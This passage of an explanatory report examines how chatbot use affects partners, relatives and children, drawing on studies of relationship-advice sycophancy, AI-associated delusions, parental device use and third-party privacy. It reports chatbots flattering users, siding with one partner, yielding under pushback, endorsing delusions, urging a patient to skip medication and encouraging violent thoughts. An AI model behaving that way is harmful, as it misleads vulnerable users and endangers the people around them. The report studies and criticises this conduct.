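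About three-quarters of Muruges's clients use ChatGPT. She doesn't tell them to stop, and she thinks it can help them calm down before they deal with a problem. Another Malaysian counsellor, Faridah Abdul Jalil, says the root cause of these couples' difficulties is poor communication and avoidance of hard conversations, not AI. That may explain why people start asking a chatbot, but its replies could still make their difficulties worse. None of these therapists reports a systematic count, and a therapist who has read about the problem is more likely to notice it.

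### Whether newer models do better

Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied its own model in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier then looked for sycophancy, judging among other things whether Claude was willing to disagree and whether it held its position when challenged.

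Claude was sycophantic in 9% of all these conversations but in 25% of those about relationships. About one in eight conversations concerned relationships, but they made up roughly a third of the sycophantic ones. In these, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's side. The 25% isn't comparable with the 51% on the Reddit posts, because most people who ask Claude for advice haven't already been found at fault.

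Anthropic offers two reasons why Claude is sycophantic more often in conversations about relationships. Claude hears only one side, and users argue with it more, disputing its replies in 21% of relationship conversations compared with 15% elsewhere. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, pushback in six more conversations per hundred would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point. Unless Claude gives way far more readily on relationships than on other subjects, the one-sided accounts or the subject itself must explain most of the difference.

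Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations containing the kinds of pressure that had made Claude give in, and used them to train newer models. It tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. When one user asked whether their texts were clingy and then disputed the answer, an older model changed its answer. Opus 4.7 maintained that the texts weren't clingy but pointed to anxious thoughts the user had described earlier.

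This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though Anthropic both trained the models and graded them. The company says it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, because much else changed between versions. If some of the failures Anthropic selected came from Opus 4.6, the test was also harder on that model than on its successor. The results cover only what Claude wrote, so they can't show whether anyone's partner was treated more fairly.

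OpenAI said in an August 2025 blog post, which Harrison Dupré quotes, that ChatGPT shouldn't answer "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. This would remove some of the flattery, but the pros and cons would still come from one partner unless the questions brought out what the boyfriend might say.

Some people say AI has already improved their relationships. In Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a woman called Kat says a chatbot's dating advice is often better than her friends' and better than her therapist's was. The men she dated don't give their view. The reporter instead used ChatGPT as a couple's counsellor together with a boyfriend. If Ruth and Colin did that, she could mention the agreement about the savings and he could mention the unanswered calls before ChatGPT gave an opinion.

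## Families of users who develop delusions or other crises

Some heavy users of chatbots come to believe things that are plainly untrue, such as that they have uncovered a message from aliens or must rescue the AI from its makers. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence. AI-associated delusions are those that appear or get worse during intensive chatbot use. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, describe three common themes: a spiritual awakening or mission, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance in which the AI loves the user back. They prefer the word "associated" because nobody has established that chatbots cause such beliefs.

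"AI psychosis" is a popular name, not a diagnosis. Besides delusions, psychosis can involve hallucinations and disordered speech, which are uncommon in the reported cases, and a doctor would normally diagnose a recognised condition such as bipolar disorder. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, which drew 97 responses in early 2026, found that most experts rejected a separate diagnostic category. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that official recognition might lead doctors and insurers to take the problem more seriously, which would help families. But it would also put an unproven cause in the name of the illness.

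Relatives can find it hard to tell a delusion from an odd opinion. If Colin told Ruth that ChatGPT was conscious, that alone wouldn't be a delusion, since Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults believed AI systems were already conscious. If he also said ChatGPT had chosen him to protect it, stopped sleeping and took her doubts as proof of a plot, she would have good reason to call a doctor.

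Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, is a less clear case. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how ChatGPT convinced him in 2025 that he had invented mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities, became less certain when nobody replied, and stopped believing it when Google's Gemini eventually told him that the discovery was impossible. His belief wasn't quite fixed, since he gave it up after a second opinion, but he had held it for weeks. Brooks and others who have had such episodes call them "spirals", a word that also covers unhealthy attachments to a chatbot.

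### What falls on relatives

Relatives first have to notice the change, which usually begins with ordinary use. A man in New York State whom NPR calls James spent $900 on computer equipment to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but didn't know what he believed. Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* describes a man known as Dex, whose wife began speaking and writing in what seemed like a foreign language. He didn't know why until he discovered she believed she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. They have two young children and are divorcing.

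Getting treatment is harder if the person feels well. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine at an event. His partner and a friend brought him to a London hospital. He believed his brain had been perfected, and he refused an antipsychotic drug, citing advice from ChatGPT. When he asked the chatbot why he was in hospital, it replied that others could easily mistake the intensity of his experience for a mental health crisis. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

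Sometimes a relative has to start that process. According to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, the uncle of Etienne Brisson, a young Canadian businessman, created an AI companion called AlisS and cut off most of his family. Brisson's mother eventually called the police, who took the uncle to a psychiatric hospital. He kept talking to AlisS there, and it promised never to leave him.

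Families may also be frightened. Harrison Dupré describes a retired woman who flew to see her son, who was in his early thirties, was using methamphetamine and had become absorbed in ChatGPT. Some nights he wouldn't let her near him but wanted to know she was there, so she sat at the top of the stairs while he screamed and threw things in the basement. She texted suicide hotlines for advice. In one of the press reports collected in *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a man with a history of mental instability and alcoholism killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had repeatedly endorsed his delusions of persecution.

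Other families live with the risk of a crisis that may not happen for months. *Lost in Delusion* also lists a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who stopped her long-term medication after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness, leaving her family waiting for a relapse.

### 185 reports to the Human Line Project

Brisson founded the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group, in March 2025 while his uncle was still in hospital. From August 2025 to February 2026, the group collected accounts through a form on its website from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or someone else's. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these reports after excluding duplicates and those with too little detail. Brisson is a co-author, but researchers at King's College London did the coding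 and analysis.

Users wrote 95 of the reports. The other 90 were second-hand: 40 from first-degree relatives (parents, children or siblings), 27 from partners, 8 from friends, 3 from former partners, 3 from in-laws and 9 from others. Pairs of clinicians recorded what each report mentioned, and a third person settled disagreements. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, or 55.1%. The rest concerned other problems or were too vague to classify, so the figures below aren't only about delusions.

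| Outcome mentioned | Second-hand reports (90) | Users' reports (95) | All reports (185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 76 (84.4%) | 29 (30.5%) | 105 (56.8%) |
| Relationship breakdown | 43 (47.8%) | 18 (18.9%) | 61 (33.0%) |
| Divorce | 11 (12.2%) | 0 | 11 (5.9%) |
| Financial loss | 11 (12.2%) | 6 (6.3%) | 17 (9.2%) |
| Loss of child custody | 5 (5.6%) | 0 | 5 (2.7%) |
| Harm to others | 2 (2.2%) | 3 (3.2%) | 5 (2.7%) |
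| Hospital admission | 20 (22.2%) | 19 (20.0%) | 39 (21.1%) |

Four second-hand reports described a suicide. Other deaths have led to lawsuits against OpenAI.

Relatives and friends mentioned isolation and broken relationships far more often than users did. One reason may be that the form they filled in had a question about whether the person had stopped engaging in real-world relationships, and tick-boxes for isolation, divorce, financial loss and loss of custody. It had no box for violence, so people may have left it out. The figure of five is also uncertain because the clinicians agreed poorly on which reports described harm to others. Their agreement score was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study also does not identify who the victims were.

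The two groups also described people of different ages. The users who wrote in had a median age of 30, and 12 were under 18, whereas the people in the second-hand reports had a median age of 38, and only one was under 18. Only ten users were recorded as married, so the absence of divorces among the users is less surprising.

Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it as a harm, but a partner or relative might. Loss of insight, meaning that a person doesn't recognise that they are ill, appeared in 60.0% of second-hand reports and 22.1% of users' own reports. Eight users reported that they had recovered, but no second-hand report described a recovery and 24 described continuing symptoms.

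Morrin and colleagues suggest that second-hand reports may also involve more severe cases. But users and second-hand reporters mentioned hospital admissions about equally often, which offers little support for this. The groups differed much more on relationships, which relatives experience directly. Users know more about the conversations, and 20 of them said the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with one second-hand report.

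None of these percentages shows how common such harm is. The 33.0% is the share of reports that mentioned a relationship breakdown, and families whose relative used a chatbot without trouble had no reason to write. The high proportion of severe cases in Brisson's first attempt to collect stories likewise reflects where he looked. He told NPR that he had messaged about 25 people who had posted on Reddit about similar experiences. Ten replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospitalisations.

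OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would have been about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and it doesn't show how many had a partner, parent or child who suffered as a result.

### What clinicians and chat logs record about families

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) published what appears to be the first medical case report of new psychosis that developed in conversation with a chatbot. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone 36 hours without sleep. She asked ChatGPT to help her find an AI version of her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. It warned her that it could never replace him, but later told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that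 she wasn't crazy. She was admitted to a psychiatric hospital hours later. She recovered on antipsychotic medication, but relapsed three months later and was briefly hospitalized again.

Pierre and colleagues mention her relatives mainly for their medical history: her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder. They don't record who took her to hospital or how her search affected anyone else mourning her brother. Shah and Morrin include more about their patient's family. The man's partner described his long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT, his family restricted his access to a laptop, and he later recognised that the chatbot had contributed to conflict with them. The report includes a written account by the patient but none by his partner.

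Parents can supply evidence that a young patient doesn't volunteer. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at an emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The case summary doesn't describe how her parents coped with three weeks of intensive treatment at home.

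Relatives often have to guess what a chatbot wrote, but chat logs can show them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users, some supplied by relatives and some through the Human Line Project. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Among 82 user messages that expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently a mix-up of the two figures.

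Moore and colleagues used 28 labels to classify messages, including one for a chatbot's claim that it understood the user better than others did. None covers advice to avoid a relative, and the researchers didn't count how many violent thoughts concerned family members. In one log, the user passed on articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted their belief in a conscious AI, and the chatbot dismissed both. The researchers didn't report what happened to those relationships. They selected logs that contained delusions, so the study can't show how often chatbots respond this way to other users.

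Where the model was known, most of the messages came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. But when *DelusionEval* (2026) gave newer models conversation histories from 18 users who had been through delusional spirals, the models still produced many of the same kinds of reply.

In January 2026 The New York Times reported what more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists had told it about their patients' use of chatbots, and Becker's Behavioral Health summarised the findings in *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). The clinicians' experiences were overwhelmingly negative, although some patients had used chatbots to practise skills or as a sounding board. In one year, a psychologist had seen seven patients whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them had no history of mental illness. A forensic psychiatrist said that in the previous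 year she had assessed about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them.

These clinicians were describing patients, so the survey contains little about the people they live with. Becker's Behavioral Health doesn't report whether the victims of the alleged crimes were relatives. The survey also can't show how common such cases are, because a psychiatrist who has treated one has more reason to talk to a reporter.

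### Support and advice for relatives

The Human Line Project runs an online community for former spiralers and for the relatives and friends of people in a spiral. It had about 200 members in early 2026 and later grew to about 400, according to The Hustle. Moderators interview applicants by video because people still in crisis used to join and post long, often AI-written defences of their beliefs. Relatives have their own channel. Dex, now a moderator, told Harrison Dupré that hearing from someone who still half believes their delusions can be traumatic for a member whose partner has disappeared or is in prison.

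The two groups also meet, which some relatives find useful. Former users can explain why the conversations felt so good, though this can be painful to hear. Dex told NPR that hearing it made him wonder whether he had failed to make his wife feel important and heard. Another member, Marie, whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, values having somewhere to talk about it without wearing out her husband and friends.

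Members use an approach called LEAP, which was developed for other forms of psychosis. The relative tries to understand and empathise with the person, finds something they can agree on, and works with them from there. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes two psychiatrists who used a similar approach with a 19-year-old patient. His parents had noticed that he was becoming secretive, and a support worker learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. The psychiatrists told him they were worried that the chatbot's advice had put his health at risk. They didn't argue about whether Noah was right, so he had less to defend.

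They also agreed with him on a plan to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks. He joined an in-person group for people with social anxiety. With his parents' agreement, he switched from daily tablets to a monthly injection. His delusions weakened over about three months, but this may have been mostly because of the injection.

Other advice is about what to look for. John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* that romantic feelings for a chatbot, or a belief that it is sentient, are signs that a user should take a break. Au Yeung and colleagues want doctors to take a "technological history", asking how long and how late at night a patient uses AI, whether they have named it, and how they react to going without it. If the patient is too ill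 to answer reliably, a relative may know about the hours and the lost sleep without having seen any messages.

There is little evidence that any of this works for relatives. Moderators say the community has helped several people out of spirals but works best for those who have already begun to doubt, some of whom might have recovered anyway. Brooks receives about as many emails from people who insist they were never delusional as from people who recognise themselves in his story. As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have tested whether a support group or a particular way of talking helps the families of people with AI-associated delusions.

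Relatives can also join groups that aren't about AI. NAMI, an American mental health organisation, runs free meetings led by family members of people with any mental health condition. These may suit someone like the woman at the top of the stairs, whose son's drug use and psychosis would have needed attention even if he had never used ChatGPT.

### Illness, chatbot or both

Psychosis can lead to heavy chatbot use. Someone who is manic may sleep very little and want to talk all night, when only a chatbot is available. Delusions have long involved new technology. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Researchers at Columbia University told Columbia Magazine that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone could cause psychosis, and suspected the people affected were already vulnerable. Shah and Morrin thought drugs were the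 more likely cause of their patient's illness. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, so some will become psychotic while using it by coincidence.

Chatbot use may also make an illness worse. After reading Ms A's chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had helped to form her delusions, which a television does not do when a patient believes it is sending messages. But her second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling.

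Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the user's vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and errors. A sleepless man might suggest to the chatbot that he has a special mission, get a reply that agrees, and stay up to discuss it. The next night he would be more tired and more certain. This seems the most plausible account of many cases, but it would hold whether the chatbot contributed very little or a great deal.

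The reports to the Human Line Project don't establish whether most of the users had been well before. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 32.4% of the reports, but the form for relatives didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among users who reported on themselves, the figure was 54.7%.

The timing of the cases suggests, but doesn't establish, that changes to ChatGPT helped cause them. Most reports that gave a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it expanded ChatGPT's memory the same month. If those changes caused psychosis, new cases should have risen among ChatGPT users and not among similar people who didn't use it. The reports include no such comparison group. The form also opened in August, so people may have been more likely to report recent events because they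 remembered them better.

Dated chat logs and medical records would help establish whether a user's delusions or the chatbot's encouragement came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans by psychiatrists in San Francisco and at Stanford to study the logs of patients with mental illness. If a patient's messages were already delusional before the chatbot endorsed anything, the chatbot is unlikely to have started the illness, though it could have prolonged it. If ordinary questions turned into delusions only after weeks of encouragement, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed. Even then, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well.

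Researchers can't ethically give vulnerable people a flattering chatbot to see whether they become psychotic. They could instead offer all patients normal treatment and randomly assign some to extra help limiting their chatbot use. If those patients recovered sooner or relapsed less often, that would be good evidence that chatbot use had been making their illness worse, though not that it had caused the first episode.

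Even if a chatbot didn't cause a relative's illness, it can still do harm by interfering with treatment. Noah's encouragement to skip doses is a fairly clear example, although the clinicians thought the young man's lack of insight might also have contributed. The London man's case is a weaker example. He cited ChatGPT when he first refused olanzapine, but he refused it again weeks later, after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, and he recovered without the drug.

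## Children whose parents rely on AI

Colin's children, unlike Ruth, can't leave him if they dislike his nightly half hour with ChatGPT. They also have little to bargain with, and they depend on his attention far more than an adult does. A small child may not notice anything unusual, having never lived in another family.

For *AI and Parenting*, the Chicago hospital Lurie Children's surveyed 1,004 American parents in April 2026. It found that 81% had used AI for parenting tasks and 31% had followed its advice over their own instincts. The most common uses were health information and meal planning, which are hardly intimate, but advice on children's behaviour came third. The hospital didn't ask how using AI this way had affected the children.

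### A parent looking at a screen

The evidence on distraction comes from a similar case, parents' use of phones and other devices. The University of Wollongong's *Research finds parents' screen time may hinder child development* describes a 2025 meta-analysis in which Marcelo Toledo-Vargas and his colleagues pooled the results of 21 studies, covering almost 15,000 children under five whose parents used a device in their presence. Harp gives the correlations in a summary of the paper for the medical digest JournalFeed.

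| Outcome for the child | Correlation with the parent's device use |
|---|---|
| Cognition | −0.14 |
| Anxious or withdrawn behaviour | 0.13 |
| Disruptive behaviour | 0.15 |
| Helpful, considerate behaviour | −0.08 |
| Attachment to the parent | −0.10 |
| The child's own screen time | 0.23 |

These links are weak. With a correlation of −0.14, about 54% of children whose parents used devices more than the typical parent would score below the median for cognition, compared with 46% of the other children. The correlations also can't show what caused what, since a parent worn out by a difficult child may use the phone more often.

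Experiments can show cause and effect, though only over a few minutes. In *Just a second, mommy's here*, Mikić, Bergmann and colleagues (2025) filmed 52 mothers with babies aged five to six months. Each mother spent eight minutes playing with her baby and another eight playing while answering text messages. In the texting period, mothers responded to only 74.6% of their babies' sounds, compared with 95.6% during play alone, and took 1.7 seconds to respond instead of 0.9. The babies also showed less pleasure.

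It is less clear that texting upset the babies. On average, they were more distressed in whichever period came second, texting or play, so they may simply have been getting tired. Mothers whose babies fussed more spent less time on the phone, which suggests that fussing can draw a mother's attention back to her baby.

In *Tiny Screens, Big Impact* (2025), Dinzinger, Greif and colleagues had mothers do a crossword on a phone for two minutes and keep a blank face for another period, in random order. Babies protested more and had faster heart rates during the crossword than during ordinary play, even though their mothers were free to talk to them and touch them.

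Lasting effects are much harder to show. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Parent smartphone use linked to slower vocabulary growth in young children* (2026) reports on 747 Norwegian children whom researchers tested yearly from about age five to seven. For each extra hour a day that the main parent spent on a smartphone, the child's vocabulary score grew by 0.42 points less a year. The researchers took phone time from the device itself and adjusted for education and income. But they found no such link with parents' social media use, which is odd if phones slow children's vocabulary by taking time from conversation.

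Matthias, Adiasto and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Smartphone Use and Children's Emotional Well-Being in Everyday Family Life*, had 131 German parents keep a diary for ten days but did not ask the children how they felt. On days when mothers reported using their phones more than usual around their child, they also thought the child had been in a worse mood. On days when fathers reported more use than usual, they thought the child had felt more excluded or less valued. Neither link appeared when the researchers used phone logs instead of parents' estimates. The researchers could have missed a small effect because only some Android users supplied logs, or guilt may have led parents to remember both more phone use and an unhappier child.

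### What carries over to chatbots

Typing to a chatbot occupies a parent's eyes and hands just as texting a friend does, so the parent will probably respond less often and more slowly to a baby nearby. A chatbot also answers within seconds, which gives the parent less reason to look up than waiting for a friend's reply would. But a parent can abandon a chatbot mid-sentence without offending anyone. No experiment described here compared using a chatbot with texting a friend.

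The effect on children also depends on when a parent uses AI. Colin types after Ruth has gone to bed, when the children are presumably asleep, so his half hour takes no attention from them unless he is short-tempered the next morning. Some parents may even gain time. Those in the Lurie Children's survey estimated that AI saved them an average of 58 minutes a week, though nobody checked the estimate or asked whether they spent any of that time with their children.

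The phone studies also can't show what happens after the parent puts the phone down. After talking to a chatbot, a father may be calmer or more convinced that his wife is to blame, and either can affect his children.

### Quarrels and illness at home

Some direct evidence exists on parental conflict, but it is second-hand or anecdotal. The mother whom ChatGPT criticised aloud in the car, with two young children in the back, told Harrison Dupré that this happened regularly. When she asked her wife not to argue in front of the children, her wife would put ChatGPT on speaker and complain to it within earshot. The account doesn't describe the children's own reactions.

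The rest of the case is inference. If a chatbot's approval makes parents less willing to make amends, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest it may, children will hear more quarrels, and frequent, hostile quarrelling between parents is bad for children whatever started it. But parents who complain to a chatbot in private may quarrel less at home. Researchers would have to count parents' quarrels to find out which effect is more common.

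A parent's illness can be more dangerous. Five reports to the Human Line Project mentioned loss of child custody, but they don't show how the children fared. Harrison Dupré also describes a woman whose husband said she had managed her bipolar disorder well for years. After she began long spiritual conversations with ChatGPT, she stopped sleeping and stopped taking her medication. She followed her husband around the house, reading aloud what ChatGPT had written about their marriage. One evening she became aggressive towards her elderly mother and shoved her husband when he intervened, and her mother called the police.

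The article mentions no children in that home, but a young child there might not have known that the behaviour was a symptom, or whom to call. Any severe mental illness in a parent carries this risk, and the chatbot added to it only to the extent that it made the illness worse.

### The boy who asked his parents not to divorce

Harrison Dupré's investigation describes a couple who had been together for nearly 15 years. They almost separated in 2023, but the husband says the next two years were very good. In the summer of 2025, his wife began going over their old disputes in long conversations with ChatGPT, and the couple started quarrelling again. During one quarrel, their ten-year-old son overheard them and texted them both, "please don't get a divorce". His mother gave the message to ChatGPT and asked it to respond.

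This is the father's account. The article doesn't report what ChatGPT wrote, whether the mother sent it or whether the boy found out. She may have wanted help deciding what to say before going to see him.

Even without a chatbot, the same quarrel would have taken away much of what the boy lost that evening, such as a peaceful home and confidence that his parents would stay together. He wanted to know whether they were going to divorce, which ChatGPT couldn't tell him. He also needed assurance about what would happen to him, which only his parents could give. A chatbot can draft the sentence "We both love you and you will always have both of us", and if his mother read it, meant it and sent it, the promise would be hers, as it would be if she sent a printed card.

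His mother's attention would have been harder to replace. To answer him herself, she would have had to think about what he had overheard and what frightened him most. She might then have realised that he needed her to come and find him. If she left that thinking to ChatGPT, she would have understood his fear less well the next morning, however kind the message was. A good draft might even have made this worse by making her feel that she had dealt with his fear.

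The mother's own words might have been worse than the AI's, since a parent in the middle of a furious argument may type "Ask your father" or nothing at all. The boy had also texted his father, and the article doesn't say what his father did about it. Parents have always asked a sister or consulted a book about what to tell a child, and nobody thinks less of them for it. *Is it a Reliable Guide* (Erol and Erol, 2026) collected written answers from 30 parents of children under three in Türkiye, some of whom asked AI how to respond to children's difficult questions.

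So a good draft would have given the boy better words, but probably not what he most needed. ChatGPT could have done more by suggesting that his mother stop arguing, go to him instead of sending a message, let him talk, and promise nothing she couldn't keep.

In the experiment closest to this kind of help, Mei, Fu and colleagues (*PACEE*, 2025) built an assistant that coaches parents through conversations about feelings with children aged three to six. It suggests open questions and optional lines for the parent to say. Sixteen parents used the assistant for one conversation with their child and an ordinary chatbot for another. The conversations were about not coming first or performing on stage. When parents used the assistant, children spoke 370 words on average, compared with 165 with the chatbot, and used 19 emotion words instead of 10.

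The children said much more, though the share of emotion words was slightly lower, at about 5% compared with 6%. Both conditions involved AI, so the experiment can't show whether PACEE is better than a parent alone. Mei and colleagues also say that more talk doesn't prove better emotional coaching. Some parents worried that relying on PACEE's phrases would weaken their own ability to talk to their children. Losing a race is also very different from a divorce, in which the parent using the AI is part of what is upsetting the child.

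Adults have complained to their therapists about receiving AI-written apologies. A ten-year-old may be less likely to recognise one, which would spare him the hurt at first. If he later found his mother's exchange with the AI on her phone, he might wonder which of her other messages she had written herself.

### A companion presented as family

Children may come to treat a parent's chatbot as somebody if the parent names it, puts it on a speaker at dinner and has it wish them goodnight. This concern rests mainly on argument, with one hint from an experiment. Mei and colleagues designed PACEE to help parents, not to talk to children, yet when the children drew pictures afterwards, 13 of the 16 showed it as a friendly figure, often a smiling character or a cartoon animal. This suggests that young children may need little encouragement to see a parent's software this way.

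If Colin's children became fond of Nora, they would depend on a relationship they hadn't chosen and couldn't maintain. It might end because Colin cancelled a subscription or the company changed the model. A parent's new human partner can leave too, but may have driven the children to school and got to know them by then, and can still see them afterwards. It would be even worse for the children if Colin asked them to keep Nora secret from Ruth.

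How a parent presents the companion matters. A parent who says "This is a computer program I like talking to" gives a child a fair idea of what it is, and a family that jokes with a talking speaker may come to no harm. But if Colin says "Nora loves you," he is asking the child to believe something he has no good evidence for.

### Whether a parent who copes better is a better parent

Colin's habit could also benefit his children. If half an hour of typing leaves him less worried about his father, he may be more patient at breakfast. For *Beyond Judgment*, Sharmin and Ratna (2026), who were particularly interested in South Asian families, surveyed 107 mothers and pregnant women, recruited mostly through Facebook groups. About 46% had at least occasionally used a chatbot to help manage anger, and 20% had turned to one when lonely at night. If this stops a mother from screaming at her toddler,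 the toddler benefits too. But the survey asked only the women, and 57% said they still missed human warmth.

Some mothers valued being able to ask questions without being criticized. One, whose relatives blamed her for her daughter's low weight, asked ChatGPT what to feed the girl. Another, afraid of being judged, searched Google after her baby fell. This privacy helps a child whose mother would otherwise ask nobody, but it could harm a child who needs a doctor if the mother relies on an online answer instead.

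Several trials suggest that chatbots can help children by teaching their parents. In rural Peru, Huaylinos Bustamante, Aguilar and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,461 caregiver-child pairs. An AI-supported parenting chatbot improved children's development at age two and a half, as did traditional home visits.

*Effectiveness of a universal digital–human parenting intervention in promoting early childhood development* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 21 preschool classes in a Chinese city to a ten-week parenting programme or a waiting list. In the programme, a chatbot delivered scripted lessons, and teachers and social workers ran group discussions. Among the 541 caregivers, those in the programme reported about 29% less physical violence against their children than those on the waiting list. They also reported less anxiety in themselves and fewer emotional problems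 in their children, but no clear difference in emotional violence or disruptive behaviour. They knew they had taken a parenting course, which may have made them reluctant to admit to hitting a child. More stressed parents were less likely to finish the programme.

Colin isn't taking lessons, so these results only partly support the defence. The Medical Republic's *ACT helps parents cope* describes a trial closer to the defence's central claim, although it didn't involve AI. Researchers in Shenzhen ran the trial with 154 parents who were the main carers of autistic children. They tested a programme based on acceptance and commitment training, which teaches people to live with painful feelings and act on what matters to them. The programme reduced parents' stress for at least six months, and the children's emotional and behavioural problems also eased. But it was also a parenting course, so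 the children may have benefited from better parenting techniques as well as calmer parents.

*AI-Assisted Parenting Guidance and Child Development* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a more direct test of AI advice. The researchers randomly assigned 78 primary-school classes in rural China, with over 2,500 children, to a parenting chatbot built on a large language model, a printed guidebook or no guidance. Comparing the chatbot with the guidebook should help show whether personal, immediate answers add anything to the same kind of advice on paper. The trial won't show what happens when a parent talks to a chatbot about loneliness or a failing marriage.

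To test that, researchers could recruit parents who already confide in a chatbot and randomly assign some to continue and others to spend the same time with a human support service. A third group could use a chatbot that asks about the children when the conversation affects them. After several months, teachers who didn't know which group a family was in could rate the children's behaviour, and older children could rate their own. Researchers could also film ordinary evenings and count how often parents responded when a child spoke.

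The parents' own answers wouldn't be enough. In Dinzinger and colleagues' crossword experiment, the mothers' heart rates fell while their babies protested.

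## Private facts and likenesses of people who did not agree

When Colin told ChatGPT about Ruth's medication, he showed how one person's privacy can depend on what other people disclose, which researchers call interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Facebook users who agreed to take part in a survey and thereby gave the firm Cambridge Analytica data about friends who hadn't agreed.

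The medication is a fact about Ruth alone, but the quarrel involves both of them, and Colin can hardly describe his part without describing hers. If his father's illness is hereditary, what Colin types about it also reveals something about his children's health, even if he never mentions them. A rule that users should discuss only themselves would therefore stop Colin from talking about much of his own life.

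### What people tell chatbots about others

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University published some written answers from users in its survey who had told AI things they would not tell other people. Many concern the writer's own health, sexuality or money, but others concern relatives and friends. Users mentioned "Bedroom problems with my spouse", a partner's cheating, their family's health and people they knew with addictions. One had told AI "Things my friends say I need to keep secret", which looks like a clear breach of confidence. Another wrote only "Spousal abuse". If that writer was the victim, telling a chatbot may have been the safest option available, and the abuser's wish for secrecy deserves little weight.

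One user discussed family and friends with AI because "I do not like to gossip". The family and friends might well prefer this, since a chatbot won't repeat the story to people they know. The quote comes from selected answers to an optional question, which can't show how common this is.

Chat logs should give a better idea, but most studies of them don't separate facts about the user from facts about other people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users revealed personal data in 35% of donated conversations, and in more than half of those about mental health or drafting emails. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About 4% of those, or roughly 17,000 messages, concerned family and relationships, though some may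 reveal only that the user is married.

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found that users pasted private texts and emails into chats word for word. They tried to count these messages with GPT-4 but dropped the category because GPT-4 mislabeled too many. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers read 200 conversations, chosen because they were likely to contain identifying details, and found such details in 106, so this can't be taken as a general rate. They describe disclosures about friends, colleagues and clients as common when the task involved those people.

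As of late 2026, no study appears to give a reliable figure for how often ordinary chats contain private facts about someone else. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people besides their main user. It recorded 123 kinds of involvement, eight of which concerned people who, like Ruth, merely appeared in the user's information.

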